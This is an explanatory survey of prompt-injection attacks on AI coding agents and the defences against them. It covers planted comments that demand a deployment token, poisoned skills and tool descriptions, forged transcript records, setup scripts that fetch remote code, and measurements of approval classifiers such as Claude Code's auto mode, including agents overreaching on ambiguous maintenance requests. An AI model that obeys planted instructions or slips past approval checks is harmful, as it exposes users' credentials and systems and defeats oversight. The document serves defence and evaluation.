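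Developers of newer models now report some tests in which the attacker can adapt. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026), Anthropic tested Haiku 5.5, its small model for quick and repetitive work, against adaptive attackers in coding and computer use. Haiku 5.5 largely matched the company's larger models. On a separate benchmark from the security firm Gray Swan, it was less resistant than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, mostly when operating graphical programs. The smaller model may therefore be a reasonable choice for a subtask that only involves code.

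### Injection rates in the system cards

A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model before release. The cards from OpenAI and Anthropic both include results from Gray Swan, which collects indirect injections through public competitions. The security writer Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's figures in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*.

| Model | Who reported the result | Within 1 attempt | Within 15 attempts |
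|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Anthropic | not given | 20.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | not given | 27.0% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | not given | 8.5% |

An attempt is one attack on one scenario, and the table gives the estimated chance that at least one attempt succeeds. OpenAI's test used 1,810 selected attacks from competitions held earlier in 2026, covering coding, other tool use and computer use. Because the attacks already existed, nobody could adjust them after seeing how Astra responded. OpenAI kept its safeguards on, so the result reflects both the model and some of its protection.

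Sol appears twice with different results, which suggests that the companies used different attacks or settings. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% therefore can't show how much safer one model is than the other. Comparisons within each company's results are more reliable, and both show a large improvement over the previous model.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that the newer Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5, or better, on every prompt injection test. But in tests of coding and computer use, it had the lowest refusal rate for malicious requests of the models Anthropic compared. These tests measure different abilities, since prompt injections come from an outsider and malicious requests come from a user who wants to do harm.

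Results for coding alone can look much better than the combined figures. VentureBeat reports that no attack on Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, succeeded in 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, even without extra safeguards. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. A coding agent that can also control a browser or desktop faces the higher rate.

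If 200 independent attempts against one target all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1.5% per attempt, at 95% confidence.

### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker can post many comments at almost no cost. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, it fails with probability 1 − *p*. If the attempts are independent, all *k* of them fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

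1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 14% after 15 attempts and 63% after 100. PYMNTS reports that Anthropic measured a 1% rate against an adaptive attacker, and describes that rate as a meaningful risk. Keeping the chance of any success in 100 attempts below 1% would require a rate of about 0.01% per attempt.

The formula assumes that attempts are independent, but in practice they often aren't. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that one strong attack on an older model succeeded 4.7% of the time, while attackers succeeded 33.6% of the time within 10 attempts and 63% within 100. If attempts were independent, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%.

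The likely reason is that some scenarios are much harder to attack than others. Suppose that attacks never work in half the scenarios and work 2% of the time in the other half. The average success rate is 1%, for which the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts. But the attacker would succeed in only about 43% of the scenarios. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore tends to overstate the risk when difficulty varies between scenarios.

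Other departures increase the risk. An attacker who learns from each failure can raise the success rate over repeated attempts. An attack that works once may keep working against every agent that uses the same model and settings. If 100 developers' agents read the same planted comment, their results are not 100 independent trials, and most of the agents may fail together. When estimating risk, it helps to consider how many different attacks someone can try, how much the attacker learns from each, and how many agents will read the one that works.

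Going from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced the injection success rate within 15 attempts from 5.5% to 2.0%. In 1,000 series of 15 attempts, the other layers would have to deal with about 20 successful injections instead of 55. That is a good reason to choose a resistant model even when a sandbox is in place.

Even if the model will probably ignore a stranger's comment, the published test results don't justify leaving a valuable credential within the agent's reach. An attacker needs only one success to steal a deployment token. The published rates come from a limited set of attacks, so they can't put an upper limit on the success rate of an attack that nobody has tried. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Opus 5 resisted every attack in 129 browser scenarios, but also cites OpenAI's admission that prompt injection may never be fully solved.

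## Protecting the agent loop: what enters the context and what stays there

A model trained to give no authority to text from strangers depends on the agent loop to identify that text. If the loop presents a planted sentence as a project rule, the training can even help the attacker, because developers want the model to follow project rules.

### How text gains authority on its way to the model

The agent loop builds each prompt from several sources, and where it places a piece of text suggests how far the model should trust it. The loop usually chooses that position by the kind of document, not by who could have written to it. Codex handles AGENTS.md this way.

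Skills can get an even better position, because the loop puts each skill's name, location and short description into the system prompt (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, *Skill-Inject*, 2026). A skill's publisher therefore writes a line or two of the agent's standing instructions. According to *Towards Secure Agent Skills* (2026), the descriptions of all installed skills enter the context before the user has asked for anything, whether or not the agent ever uses them.

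An MCP server also supplies a description of each tool it offers, and the loop adds these descriptions to the context alongside those of the agent's own tools. Each description is free text, so it can contain instructions, and it reaches the model even if the model never calls the tool.

Text that the agent fetches, such as an issue or a tool's reply, starts with less authority. However, the name of a familiar service can make it look like internal data, as happened with Sentry's error reports.

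The loop also returns text that the agent produced. When a conversation grows too long, the loop replaces the older turns with a summary. Many agents save notes for later sessions, and some start subagents that each handle part of a job and report back. All of this text can be untrustworthy even though the agent wrote it, because the agent may have taken the content from a stranger's comment.

### How a planted claim outlives its source

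Suppose a stranger comments on the failing test's issue that, as a project rule, every fix must be verified by sending the deployment token to an outside address. The agent doesn't act on the comment today, but the claim can still survive:

1. The agent reads the comment. The tool result still shows that it came from an issue and who posted it.
2. The loop summarises the session so far. The summary mentions that fixes need token verification, but not who claimed so.
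3. The agent saves notes about how the project works, including the supposed rule.
4. A week later, the loop loads the notes into a new session as guidance. By then, a maintainer may have deleted the comment.
5. The agent hands part of the new job to a subagent and includes the rule in the assignment. The subagent now receives it from the agent that gives it its orders.

The model never has to obey a stranger at any of these steps. It only has to repeat a claim without its source.

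*Ring-0 by Default* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested several of these links in Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI. In some runs a fixed script replaced the model, so those results show what the harness does regardless of the model. Text that the script wrote to a memory file reappeared in the model's input at the next session in all three products, and a note in the user's personal memory file reappeared in every project. After the file was deleted, the saved transcript still contained the text.

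The transcript is also a weak point. When the researchers added a forged record in the right format and resumed the session, each product loaded it as a message from the user in eight runs out of eight. A stranger who can only post comments can't edit the transcript file, but a command the agent runs may be able to, since Claude Code and Codex CLI could both rewrite their own transcripts with permission checks turned off.

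Subagent reports carry a label naming the sender. The researchers had a subagent write a false label into its own report. Claude Code rewrote the false label and Gemini CLI enclosed the report in a structured format, so the false label could not pass for the real one in either tool. In Codex CLI, nothing distinguished the false label from the real one.

These experiments did not measure how often an attack succeeds. One of them suggests that agents don't believe every note. A false date in a file changed no decision in 30 runs, because the agents checked the computer's clock. But when a tool returned a false time, they accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent can easily check a date, but it may have no way to check a supposed project rule.

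### Tests of poisoned skills

Skills are hard to defend because they consist of instructions. A filter that looks for instructions hidden in data is little use when the whole file is supposed to instruct the agent. Whether an instruction is harmful can also depend on the company using the skill. Schmotz and colleagues give the example of a presentation skill that tells the agent to back up every edited file to a server, which could be a legitimate backup or data theft depending on who owns the server.

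They inserted such instructions into 23 skills and tested models from late 2025. When the prompt contained no policy on the requested action, agents carried out between 41% (Claude Haiku 4.5) and 79% (Gemini 3 Flash) of the ambiguous instructions. A policy forbidding the action generally lowered the rate but did not stop the attacks. Instructions hidden in a script succeeded more often than those in plain text, partly because models ran scripts without reading them. The size of that effect is unclear because the paper's text gives an average gain of more than 30 percentage points, while its table gives 18 and 9.

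Ning, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillHarm*, tested newer models and followed skills from one session to the next. In 687 of their 879 test cases, the poisoned skill causes harm during the task that uses it. In the other 192, the first task looks harmless, but a helper script quietly rewrites other files in the skill, and the harm comes when a later task uses the changed version. An automatic check of the machine's final state decided whether each attack had succeeded:

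| Harness and model | Harm in the same session | Harm in a later session | Harm in a later session, when the agent used the poisoned file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Opus 4.7 | 27.4% | 9.4% | 41.5% |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.6 | 52.4% | 51.6% | 70.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.5 | 81.4% | 65.6% | 72.7% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 86.3% | 69.3% | 77.4% |
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 3 Flash | 63.8% | 45.8% | 61.4% |
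| OpenCode, Qwen-3.6 27B | 53.9% | 51.6% | 65.0% |
| OpenCode, GLM-5.2 | 52.0% | 42.4% | 58.8% |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 48.8% | 32.8% | 58.0% |

The last column shows that in many of the failed attacks the agent never used the poisoned file. This makes Opus 4.7's 9.4% less reassuring, because a version of the model that used skills more thoroughly might do worse. Splitting the attack between sessions also made it harder to notice. Sonnet 4.6 explicitly refused 25.3% of the same-session attacks but only 2.1% of the delayed ones.

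A completed task does not show that the session was free of attacks. Both the user's task and the attack succeeded in 30.1% of the same-session runs, averaged over six of the agents. The delayed attacks all used one method of rewriting the skill and drew on only 12 pairs of tasks, so their rates are less general than the number of test cases suggests.

### Older tests of tool descriptions and instruction files

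The evidence on the other two routes dates from 2025. *QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used an automated search to write tool descriptions that would make an agent run a harmful command whatever the user had asked for. It tested each agent with 10 commands and 10 unrelated requests per command. On simulated copies of five coding agents running Claude 4 Sonnet, the command ran in 87% of cases on average. The same descriptions worked in about 50% of cases on the real products and in 26% on simulated agents running other models.

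The search depended heavily on knowing the agent's system prompt or a similar one. In a smaller version of the test, the success rate was 70% with the exact prompt, 71% with a related version found online, and 20% with no prompt. Keeping the prompt secret therefore gives little protection once a similar version has leaked. A filter for unnatural wording did not help either, because the malicious descriptions read more smoothly than most genuine ones.

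*Your AI, My Shell* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) tested 314 attack instructions planted in the rule files that developers download to guide Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Both editors were allowed to run commands without asking, so the results show how readily the models followed the files but don't show how well approval prompts work. The editors ran a command matching the attacker's aim in 41% to 84% of cases, depending on the project, editor and model. In a manual check, 89.6% of these successful attacks carried out the intended action in full.

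The same model behaved differently in different software. Gemini 2.5 Pro ran a matching command in 76.8% of cases in Cursor and 41.1% in Copilot. The developer's request made little difference, since agents found and read the poisoned file even when the request didn't mention it. The wording of the planted text mattered much more, and two variants almost never worked.

None of these studies includes Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra, so the percentages shouldn't be read as current rates. The studies are still relevant because they concern text that the loop presents as guidance, and a model that resists instructions in a web page may not resist them there.

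### Waiting until the user trusts the project

The simplest defence is to leave out everything the project supplies until the user says the project is trustworthy. Zhu and colleagues call this project trust and define it as covering a repository's configuration, instructions and executable resources. In Codex, a setting marks each project as trusted or untrusted.

The developer has to decide whether to trust a project before anything in it can take effect. Liu and colleagues cite acknowledged flaws in Claude Code and Copilot that let attackers run commands before the trust prompt appeared. Asking again when the protected files change also helps, because an update can make a previously safe project unsafe.

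In the running example, project trust would keep out an AGENTS.md that a stranger had altered in a copy of the repository, but not the comment, which the agent fetches later as ordinary task material. It would also keep out the project's legitimate guidance, including the command that runs the tests, which the developer would then have to type. In the tests by Zhu and colleagues, Gemini CLI would not start at all in an untrusted folder. If a tool blocks work this often, people will probably learn to click "trust" without looking.

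### Pinning and reviewing extensions

Skills and MCP servers come from outside the project, so they need a separate check. Pinning them means recording the exact version that someone reviewed, usually with a cryptographic hash (a short value that changes if any file changes), and refusing to load any other version. This guards against a "rug pull", in which the supplier changes a skill or server after someone has approved it.

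Checking a skill only at installation would miss the delayed attacks in *SkillHarm*, because the skill changes later, on the user's own machine. The harness should compare the skill's files with the recorded version every time it loads them, and ideally prevent the agent's processes from writing to them. It should also compare tool descriptions with a recorded version each time they are loaded, since a server can change them without changing anything on the user's machine.

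Pinning a version doesn't help if that version is malicious, so the review also has to be good. *SkillSecurer* (2026) cites a benchmark on which conventional scanners found only 21% to 35% of prompt-injection and agent-control attacks, while detectors based on language models found up to 98%. Ning and colleagues measured detection rates below that 98% using attacks they wrote to fit each skill and revised whenever a detector flagged them. The best of the scanner settings they tried found 55.6% of the same-session attacks and 68.8% of the delayed ones. A scanner can reject obvious cases, but a person should still read the scripts. Schmotz and colleagues advise giving even an installed skill only the permissions it needs.

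In the failing-test example, this would stop a testing skill from gaining a new step that reads the token. It would also delay bug fixes and security updates until someone had reviewed them, and rule out skills that improve themselves by rewriting their own instructions. The stranger's comment would still reach the agent, because issues aren't installed or pinned.

### Keeping track of where text came from

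Taint tracking deals with the comment itself. The harness labels each piece of data with its origin, carries the label along when other data is derived from it, and checks the label before a sensitive action. If *y* is computed from *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the usual rule is

trust(*y*) = min(trust(*x*₁), …, trust(*x*ₙ)),

so that a result is only as trustworthy as its least trusted input.

In ordinary software, a tracker can often identify which inputs affected a result. This is difficult with a language model because anything in its context may have influenced its output. To be safe, the harness should therefore treat everything the model proposes after reading the stranger's comment as tainted. It could then let the agent edit the project but require the developer's approval before the agent reads a credential or contacts an outside address.

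A harness has to keep the origin label outside the text, because whoever writes the text can imitate a label inside it, as the false sender line in Codex CLI shows. It can record the origin in a separate field that the model can't change, and store that field with every summary, note and subagent assignment. When the agent read the false rule about tokens a week later, the rule would still be labelled as a claim from an outside commenter. Li and colleagues list provenance for notes among the protections that still need to be built.

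The strict rule causes more interruptions. An outsider commenting on an issue may correctly point out that the test fails because of an outdated package. The agent then needs approval to download the new version, and so does every later download in that session. Starting a fresh session clears the label safely only if no tainted notes carry over. A team could also forbid the agent to save tainted notes, but then the agent would have to rediscover any workaround it had learned from a user.

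### A reader without tools

Another way to limit the taint is to keep the comment out of the main model's context. A separate model with no tools reads the issue and passes on only a few items in a fixed form, such as the name of the failing test and the version in which it began to fail. Even if the stranger's comment misleads the separate model, that model cannot fetch the token or send it anywhere.

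If the reader returns free text, that text can contain an instruction. If the reader can instead return only the name of one of the project's existing tests, an attacker has almost no way to pass an instruction to the agent, but may still get the agent to look at the wrong test.

An ordinary subagent doesn't provide this separation. In all 45 of Li and colleagues' runs, a subagent could write outside the project folder exactly when its parent could, so whoever sets up a reader has to remove its tools explicitly.

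Anything that doesn't fit the form is lost. A good bug report may explain the cause in a paragraph or suggest a fix, but the agent repairing the code would see neither.

### Fixing the plan before reading: CaMeL

The tool-less reader protects the acting model from one document, but the acting model may still change its plans after reading another. A stricter design fixes the agent's plan before it reads anything except the user's request. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents the fullest version, CaMeL.

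CaMeL uses two models and an interpreter. The privileged model receives the user's request and writes a short program listing the tool calls needed to fulfil it. It doesn't receive the results of those calls. When a step depends on the meaning of untrusted text, the program passes the text to a quarantined model, which has no tools and must answer in the format the program specifies. The interpreter runs the program, tracks where each value came from and who may receive it, and checks this against a written policy before every tool call.

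For the failing test, the program might fetch the issue, get the name of the test from the quarantined model, run that test and continue from there. No line of the program reads the deployment token, and nothing in the comment can add a line that does. If another job needed the token, the policy could forbid sending it to an address taken from an issue.

The guarantee does not depend on either model resisting prompt injection. If the interpreter works correctly and the policy is right, untrusted text can't introduce a tool call that the program doesn't contain or send protected data where the policy forbids. It can still make a value wrong, for example if a comment causes the quarantined model to return the wrong test name or misreport the issue's contents.

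On AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks such as handling email and making bank payments, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks with this protection, against 84% for the same kind of agent without it. That is a modest drop for a guarantee that doesn't depend on which attacks were tested. However, an assistant asked to pay a bill usually knows the necessary steps from the start.

### Why coding strains a fixed plan

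A coding agent often doesn't know in advance which actions a task will require. It can't tell which file to edit until it has seen the error, and the first edit may reveal another error. Skills pose the same problem, according to Schmotz and colleagues, because defences like CaMeL assume that trusted sources determine the agent's actions in advance, while a skill supplies new instructions during the work. A team could let the privileged model read a skill that someone has reviewed and pinned, but that only helps with instructions known beforehand.

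The privileged model could write a general loop instead: run the test, give the error and the relevant files to the quarantined model, apply the edit it returns, and repeat until the test passes. This still keeps the token and outside addresses out of the plan. But the edit is untrusted data, and the next test run executes it. An attacker who misleads the quarantined model can put harmful code into the edit and have it run without changing the plan. The protection then depends on what the test process can reach. Forbidding the agent to run tainted code would prevent this, but it would also stop the agent from checking its own fix.

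Letting the privileged model revise the plan after seeing the error would restore most of the agent's flexibility, but it would also give the attacker another chance to influence the plan. The developer could approve each revision, though a long repair may involve dozens.

Separating control from data therefore suits some coding jobs much better than others. Cline's issue-sorting agent had shell access and read titles written by strangers. It could have sorted the issues with a fixed plan and a reader that chose from a list of labels. At worst, a malicious title would then have put an issue in the wrong category.

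## Protecting the agent loop: deciding whether an action may run

Labelling text by origin and fixing the plan in advance limit what a stranger can influence, but an agent repairing a failing test will still propose actions nobody foresaw. The agent loop has to run each one, refuse it or ask someone. It can decide using an allow list (named actions that run without asking), a deny list (named actions that never run), the developer's approval, or an approval classifier. Most products combine several of these.

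| Way of deciding | What it sees | When it acts | What it costs | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allow list | The name and text of the action | At once, before the action | Writing and pruning the rules | If too narrow, as extra prompts; if too broad, not at all |
| Deny list | The name and text of the action | At once, before the action | A rule for every way of doing the forbidden thing | Not at all, because an unlisted wording simply runs |
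| Human approval | The prompt, plus whatever the person knows or looks up | Before the action, while the agent waits | Time and attention | As a habitual "yes" that the log records as consent |
| Approval classifier | In Claude Code, the user's messages and the agent's tool calls | Before the action, after a short delay | Extra model calls | As a refusal of safe work, or, for a missed danger, not at all |

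People complain about mistaken refusals but usually don't notice mistaken approvals, so a team that adjusts its settings only in response to complaints will tend to loosen them.

### Allow lists and deny lists

With an allow list, the harness refuses an action that nobody anticipated or refers it to a reviewer, whereas with a deny list the action runs. Saltzer and Schroeder recommended the allow-list approach in 1975, under the name "fail-safe defaults", because a mistake in an allow list tends to cause a refusal that somebody soon notices.

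An allow list keeps this advantage only while its entries are narrow. Many developers allow an interpreter, a program that runs whatever code it receives, and so in effect allow everything. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had written an allow rule for the shell by June 2026. It counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% who allowed an interpreter. Cline's issue-sorting agent had the same weakness. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) noted that its launch settings approved the shell in advance.

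A rule that looks narrow can let a lot of code run. If a developer allows the command that runs the tests, the rule also covers every test that the agent or a contributor writes later, because the command stays the same when the tests change.

Deny lists have a different problem because the same operation can be expressed in many ways. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) includes a benchmark of 313 cases for testing an agent's controls. Only 74 are openly dangerous operations, while 122, in fifteen families, are attempts to get a forbidden operation past the controls, mostly by expressing it differently. These counts reflect how much variety the benchmark's designers thought they had to cover, and don't measure how often such attempts succeed. A deny list is still useful against honest mistakes, since an agent with no reason to disguise a command will often use the ordinary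 wording, but it is a weak defence against an attacker who can choose the wording.

### Human approval and approval fatigue

A developer knows things that no rule contains, such as whether today's job really involves the deployment token. But a long session can produce dozens or hundreds of permission prompts, and people stop reading them, which is known as approval fatigue. (A prompt can also mislead someone who does read it.)

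Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, reported that users accepted 93% of permission prompts, and in August the company reported 97%. Most of the commands are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users are careless. Users also rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval, so they do reject some kinds of request.

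Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded the tester's answer. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Claude Code's auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

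The testers worked in an environment built for the study, so none of their own code or credentials was at risk. A developer on a company's live servers might read more carefully. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. The comparison leaves out false alarms, so a reviewer that refused every command would have scored 100%. Anthropic, which commissioned and published the study, sells the product that came out ahead.

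Even so, the gap is very large. The testers refused only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode let through. Requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, compared with 937 for auto mode alone, so in this experiment a tired human reviewer added almost no protection beyond the classifier.

Real sessions give weaker evidence in the same direction. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety monitoring had already flagged. It found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. A model graded the harm. The comparison was not randomised, so part of the difference may come from the kinds of work people do in each mode.

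Many developers have stopped reviewing commands altogether. Anthropic found that 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks turned off. For those users, the alternative to an imperfect classifier is no review.

### The text of a command and its effect

A reviewer can judge a proposed file edit by reading it, because the edit contains the change it will make. But a shell command may contain just the name of a program, and what that program does depends on other files.

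*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example. A user asks an agent to remove old build files and recompile the project, and the agent proposes the usual command. In one workspace, the project's cleanup step deletes only the build folder. In another, it deletes the source code and the repository's history. Because the command is identical in both, a rule that examines only its text must either allow both or block both, and will be wrong in one of them. A rule on the effect, such as "nothing may delete the source code", separates the two cases, but the harness can't apply it from the command alone.

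In this example, reading the files that the command invokes would be enough to decide whether it may run. It would not have been enough in a June 2026 demonstration by 0DIN, Mozilla's programme for finding security flaws in AI systems. *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine* (Hall and Engelbrecht, 2026) describes a repository with ordinary setup notes and software that stops with a routine error until someone runs the setup step. The researchers asked Claude Code to get the project working. It met the error, followed the notes and ran the step, which fetched and executed content from a location that the researchers controlled. This gave them control of the machine with the developer's privileges.

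The harmful content was never in the repository, so no scanner, human reviewer or agent could have found it there. A careful reader of the setup script could have noticed that it ran something from outside the repository, but not what it would run. The failed assumption was that a project's files determine what its setup step does.

Hall and Engelbrecht recommend that agents show what a setup command will run, including the scripts it calls and anything those scripts fetch. This helps only if the harness then executes the same copy it displayed, because the attacker can change the outside content at any time. Hall and Engelbrecht report one demonstration and no success rate, but the gap they exploited doesn't depend on the model being easy to fool, since following a project's setup instructions is part of an agent's normal work.

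### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Auto mode combines fixed rules, a scan of incoming text and an approval classifier. In the example of the failing test, the process described in Anthropic's March post works like this:

1. When the session enters auto mode, the harness sets aside allow rules that are known to permit arbitrary code, such as those for the whole shell or for an interpreter. Narrower rules stay in force. Anthropic admits that its list of broad rules is bound to be incomplete.
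2. The agent reads the test file and searches the code. A built-in allow list lets these actions run because they can't change anything.
3. Before the result of any tool reaches the model, an injection filter scans it. If a stranger's comment looks suspicious, the filter adds a warning that tells the model to keep to the user's request. The comment itself stays in the context.
4. The agent edits a source file in the project. The edit runs without a check by the classifier, on the grounds that the developer can review it later through version control.
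5. The agent proposes a shell command that no remaining rule covers. The first stage of the classifier answers only yes or no, with an instruction to block when in doubt.
6. If the first stage objects, the second stage examines the same material again and reasons about it before deciding. It either lets the command run or sends a refusal with a reason, and the agent looks for a safer way.
7. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness turns to the developer. If the agent is running with nobody to ask, the harness ends the process.

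The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. Anthropic withholds the explanations so that the agent can't use them to persuade the classifier to approve an action, and withholds the output because it can contain planted instructions. If the agent proposes sending the deployment token to an outside address, the classifier doesn't need the comment that suggested it, because the proposal doesn't match the developer's request for a repaired test.

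When the agent names a job to cancel, the classifier can't determine without the output whether the name came from a search or a guess. It can examine a script that the agent wrote during the session, because the text was part of a tool call, but it may see only the name of a script that came with the repository.

Subagents need extra checks because they receive the main agent's assignment as if it were the user's request, which makes everything in it look authorised. The classifier therefore reviews the assignment before the subagent receives it, and can block it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews its actions, but can then only attach a warning to the subagent's report.

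Since March, Anthropic has started giving the classifier some facts about the environment, such as whether the destination of an upload is public or private. It has also added "hard denies", categories of action that the classifier should never approve even if the user asks, including sending secrets outside. Enforcing these bans still depends on a model recognising that an action falls under one of them.

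Auto mode became the default on most individual and team plans on 14 August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), it is now the built-in starting mode on every plan, and a repository's settings cannot select it. If those settings specify auto mode, Claude Code uses its built-in default instead of the mode in the user's settings. Since that default is now auto mode, a developer who prefers manual approval should check which mode a session has started in.

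### Why the measured miss rates range from 5.7% to 81%

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, published what they describe as the first independent evaluation of auto mode in April 2026. Their result is far worse than any of Anthropic's:

| Who ran or commissioned the test | Dangerous actions in the test | Share that auto mode missed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, March | 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out | 5.7% |
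| Anthropic, August, with Apollo Research | Synthetic attacks inserted into real coding sessions | 7% |
| Anthropic, August | 1,053 clearly dangerous commands from the study with paid testers | 11% |
| Anthropic, March | 52 real actions in which an agent overreached | 17% |
| Ji and colleagues, April | 142 unsafe actions that followed ambiguous requests | 81% |

Anthropic calls the 17% "the honest number" because those actions came from real sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. With only 52 cases, about nine of them missed, the true rate for such actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For instance, a user who asks the agent to tidy up a pull request has not agreed to let it overwrite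 the pull request's history.

The same post reports a false-alarm rate of 0.4% on 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, which would mean about one mistaken refusal in a session of 300 similar calls. The classifier's first stage alone would have refused 8.5% of the harmless calls, and the second stage reduces this to 0.4%. But the second stage also overrules some correct refusals, which raised the share of missed data thefts from 1.8% to 5.7%.

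The 7% comes from a two-week exercise with Apollo Research, a British AI safety company. Apollo gave Anthropic a set of successful attacks, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it with those attacks and others it had withheld. The miss rate over both sets fell from 12% to 7%. This may understate how often the classifier misses new attacks, since Anthropic had studied some of those in the test. However, the strengthened classifier also caught about half of the withheld attacks that the earlier version had missed.

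Ji and colleagues chose much harder cases. They wrote 128 requests for routine maintenance, such as cancelling old computing jobs or deleting stale branches, and varied how precise and how risky each one was. In a typical request, the user asks the agent to cancel their own old job for a certain ticket, but jobs with very similar names belong to other people or are still needed. The agent, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, attempted 253 actions that changed something, and 142 of these affected something outside the user's request. Auto mode allowed 115 of those 142 unsafe actions, which is the 81%.

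Part of the difference comes from coverage. The researchers had replaced the real maintenance tools with stand-ins, and when an agent couldn't find the tool it expected, it often edited the project file that recorded the jobs or stored objects. These edits took place inside the project folder, so the classifier never reviewed them. If *u* is the share of unsafe actions that bypass the classifier and *c* is the share it misses among the rest, the overall miss rate is

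*u* + (1 − *u*)*c*.

In this test, 51 of the 142 unsafe actions were file edits, so *u* was 35.9%. The classifier missed 64 of the other 91, so *c* was 70.3%, and the formula gives an overall rate of 81%. If *c* had been only 17%, the overall rate would still have been about 47%. A classifier can't catch actions it never receives, so a team whose repository contains files that control live systems shouldn't exempt those files from review.

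Most of the gap, however, comes from the choice of cases, because even among the actions it reviewed, the classifier missed 70.3% of those it should have blocked. The list of jobs shows which ones belong to the user, but the classifier could not see it because Anthropic withholds tool output to protect the classifier from planted text. False alarms also rose, to 31.9% of the safe actions it reviewed. Ji and colleagues placed nearly all of their actions close to the limit of what the user had authorised, whereas most actions in ordinary work are nowhere near it.

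They stress that their rate is not comparable with Anthropic's 17% and does not contradict it. Their study used one model, ran each request once, and relied on another Claude model to judge the actions, although a human reviewer agreed with that model on 44 of 50 samples. Anthropic has also changed the classifier since. Auto mode helped little with this kind of work, and that finding is the most likely to last. The agent completed 32.8% of the tasks safely with auto mode and 29.7% with permission checks turned off.

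### Tests with planted instructions

Ji and colleagues left out prompt injection, so Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to test it. Trajectory Labs ran 72 attack scenarios ten times each, using a browser connection it had built for Claude Code and Codex. No attempt succeeded against Fable 5, Opus 5 or Sonnet 5 in auto mode. But even with permission checks turned off, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. Auto mode therefore had almost nothing to stop, which makes the test weak evidence about its classifier, though it is good evidence about the models.

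The Codex results show more clearly what automatic approval contributes. With GPT-5.6 Sol, 19.03% of attacks succeeded when Codex had full access, and 5.83% when its automatic reviewer checked the actions. The reviewer cut the success rate by about 70%. Trajectory Labs tested the versions available in mid-July, and OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer. The attacks had also been optimised against the older Opus 4.7, so none of the models faced an attacker who had adapted to it.

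Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn* reports an attack that researchers at the AI Now Institute demonstrated in July 2026. When a user asked Claude Code or Codex to run a security check on a hostile code library, the library could get harmful code past the agent's automatic approval.

Commenting on Anthropic's figures in August, Willison (2026) accepted that auto mode is better than constant prompts but asked for more independent confirmation. He doubts that any version of it could stop a third-party package whose test instructions call for a second, malicious package. The 0DIN demonstration is similar, because in both cases the agent follows plausible project instructions and the harm is in code that the classifier has not read.

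### Deciding after a trial run

If the text of a command doesn't reveal its effect, the harness can run the command in isolation and observe what it does. Caper, a system built by Wu, Chen and colleagues, takes a snapshot of the container (an isolated environment) where the agent works, then runs the command there with the network disconnected. It records file changes, attempted network connections and reads of credentials in a short report, which a model compares with the user's request. If the model approves the command, Caper keeps the result and passes the output to the agent. If the model refuses, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent the reason.

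To test it, the researchers built 102 tasks in which a tool that the user asks the agent to run also deletes or overwrites a protected file. Each task has a safe twin with the same request and the same command, but a harmless tool. An approver that can't tell the twins apart must either let the harm through or block legitimate work:

| Approver | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Safe twins blocked at least once |
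|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | not applicable |
| CARE, a rule checker that refers unclear cases to a model | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| A model that reads the whole conversation | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with its own prediction of the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, with the observed effects (Caper) | 7.8% | 1.0% |

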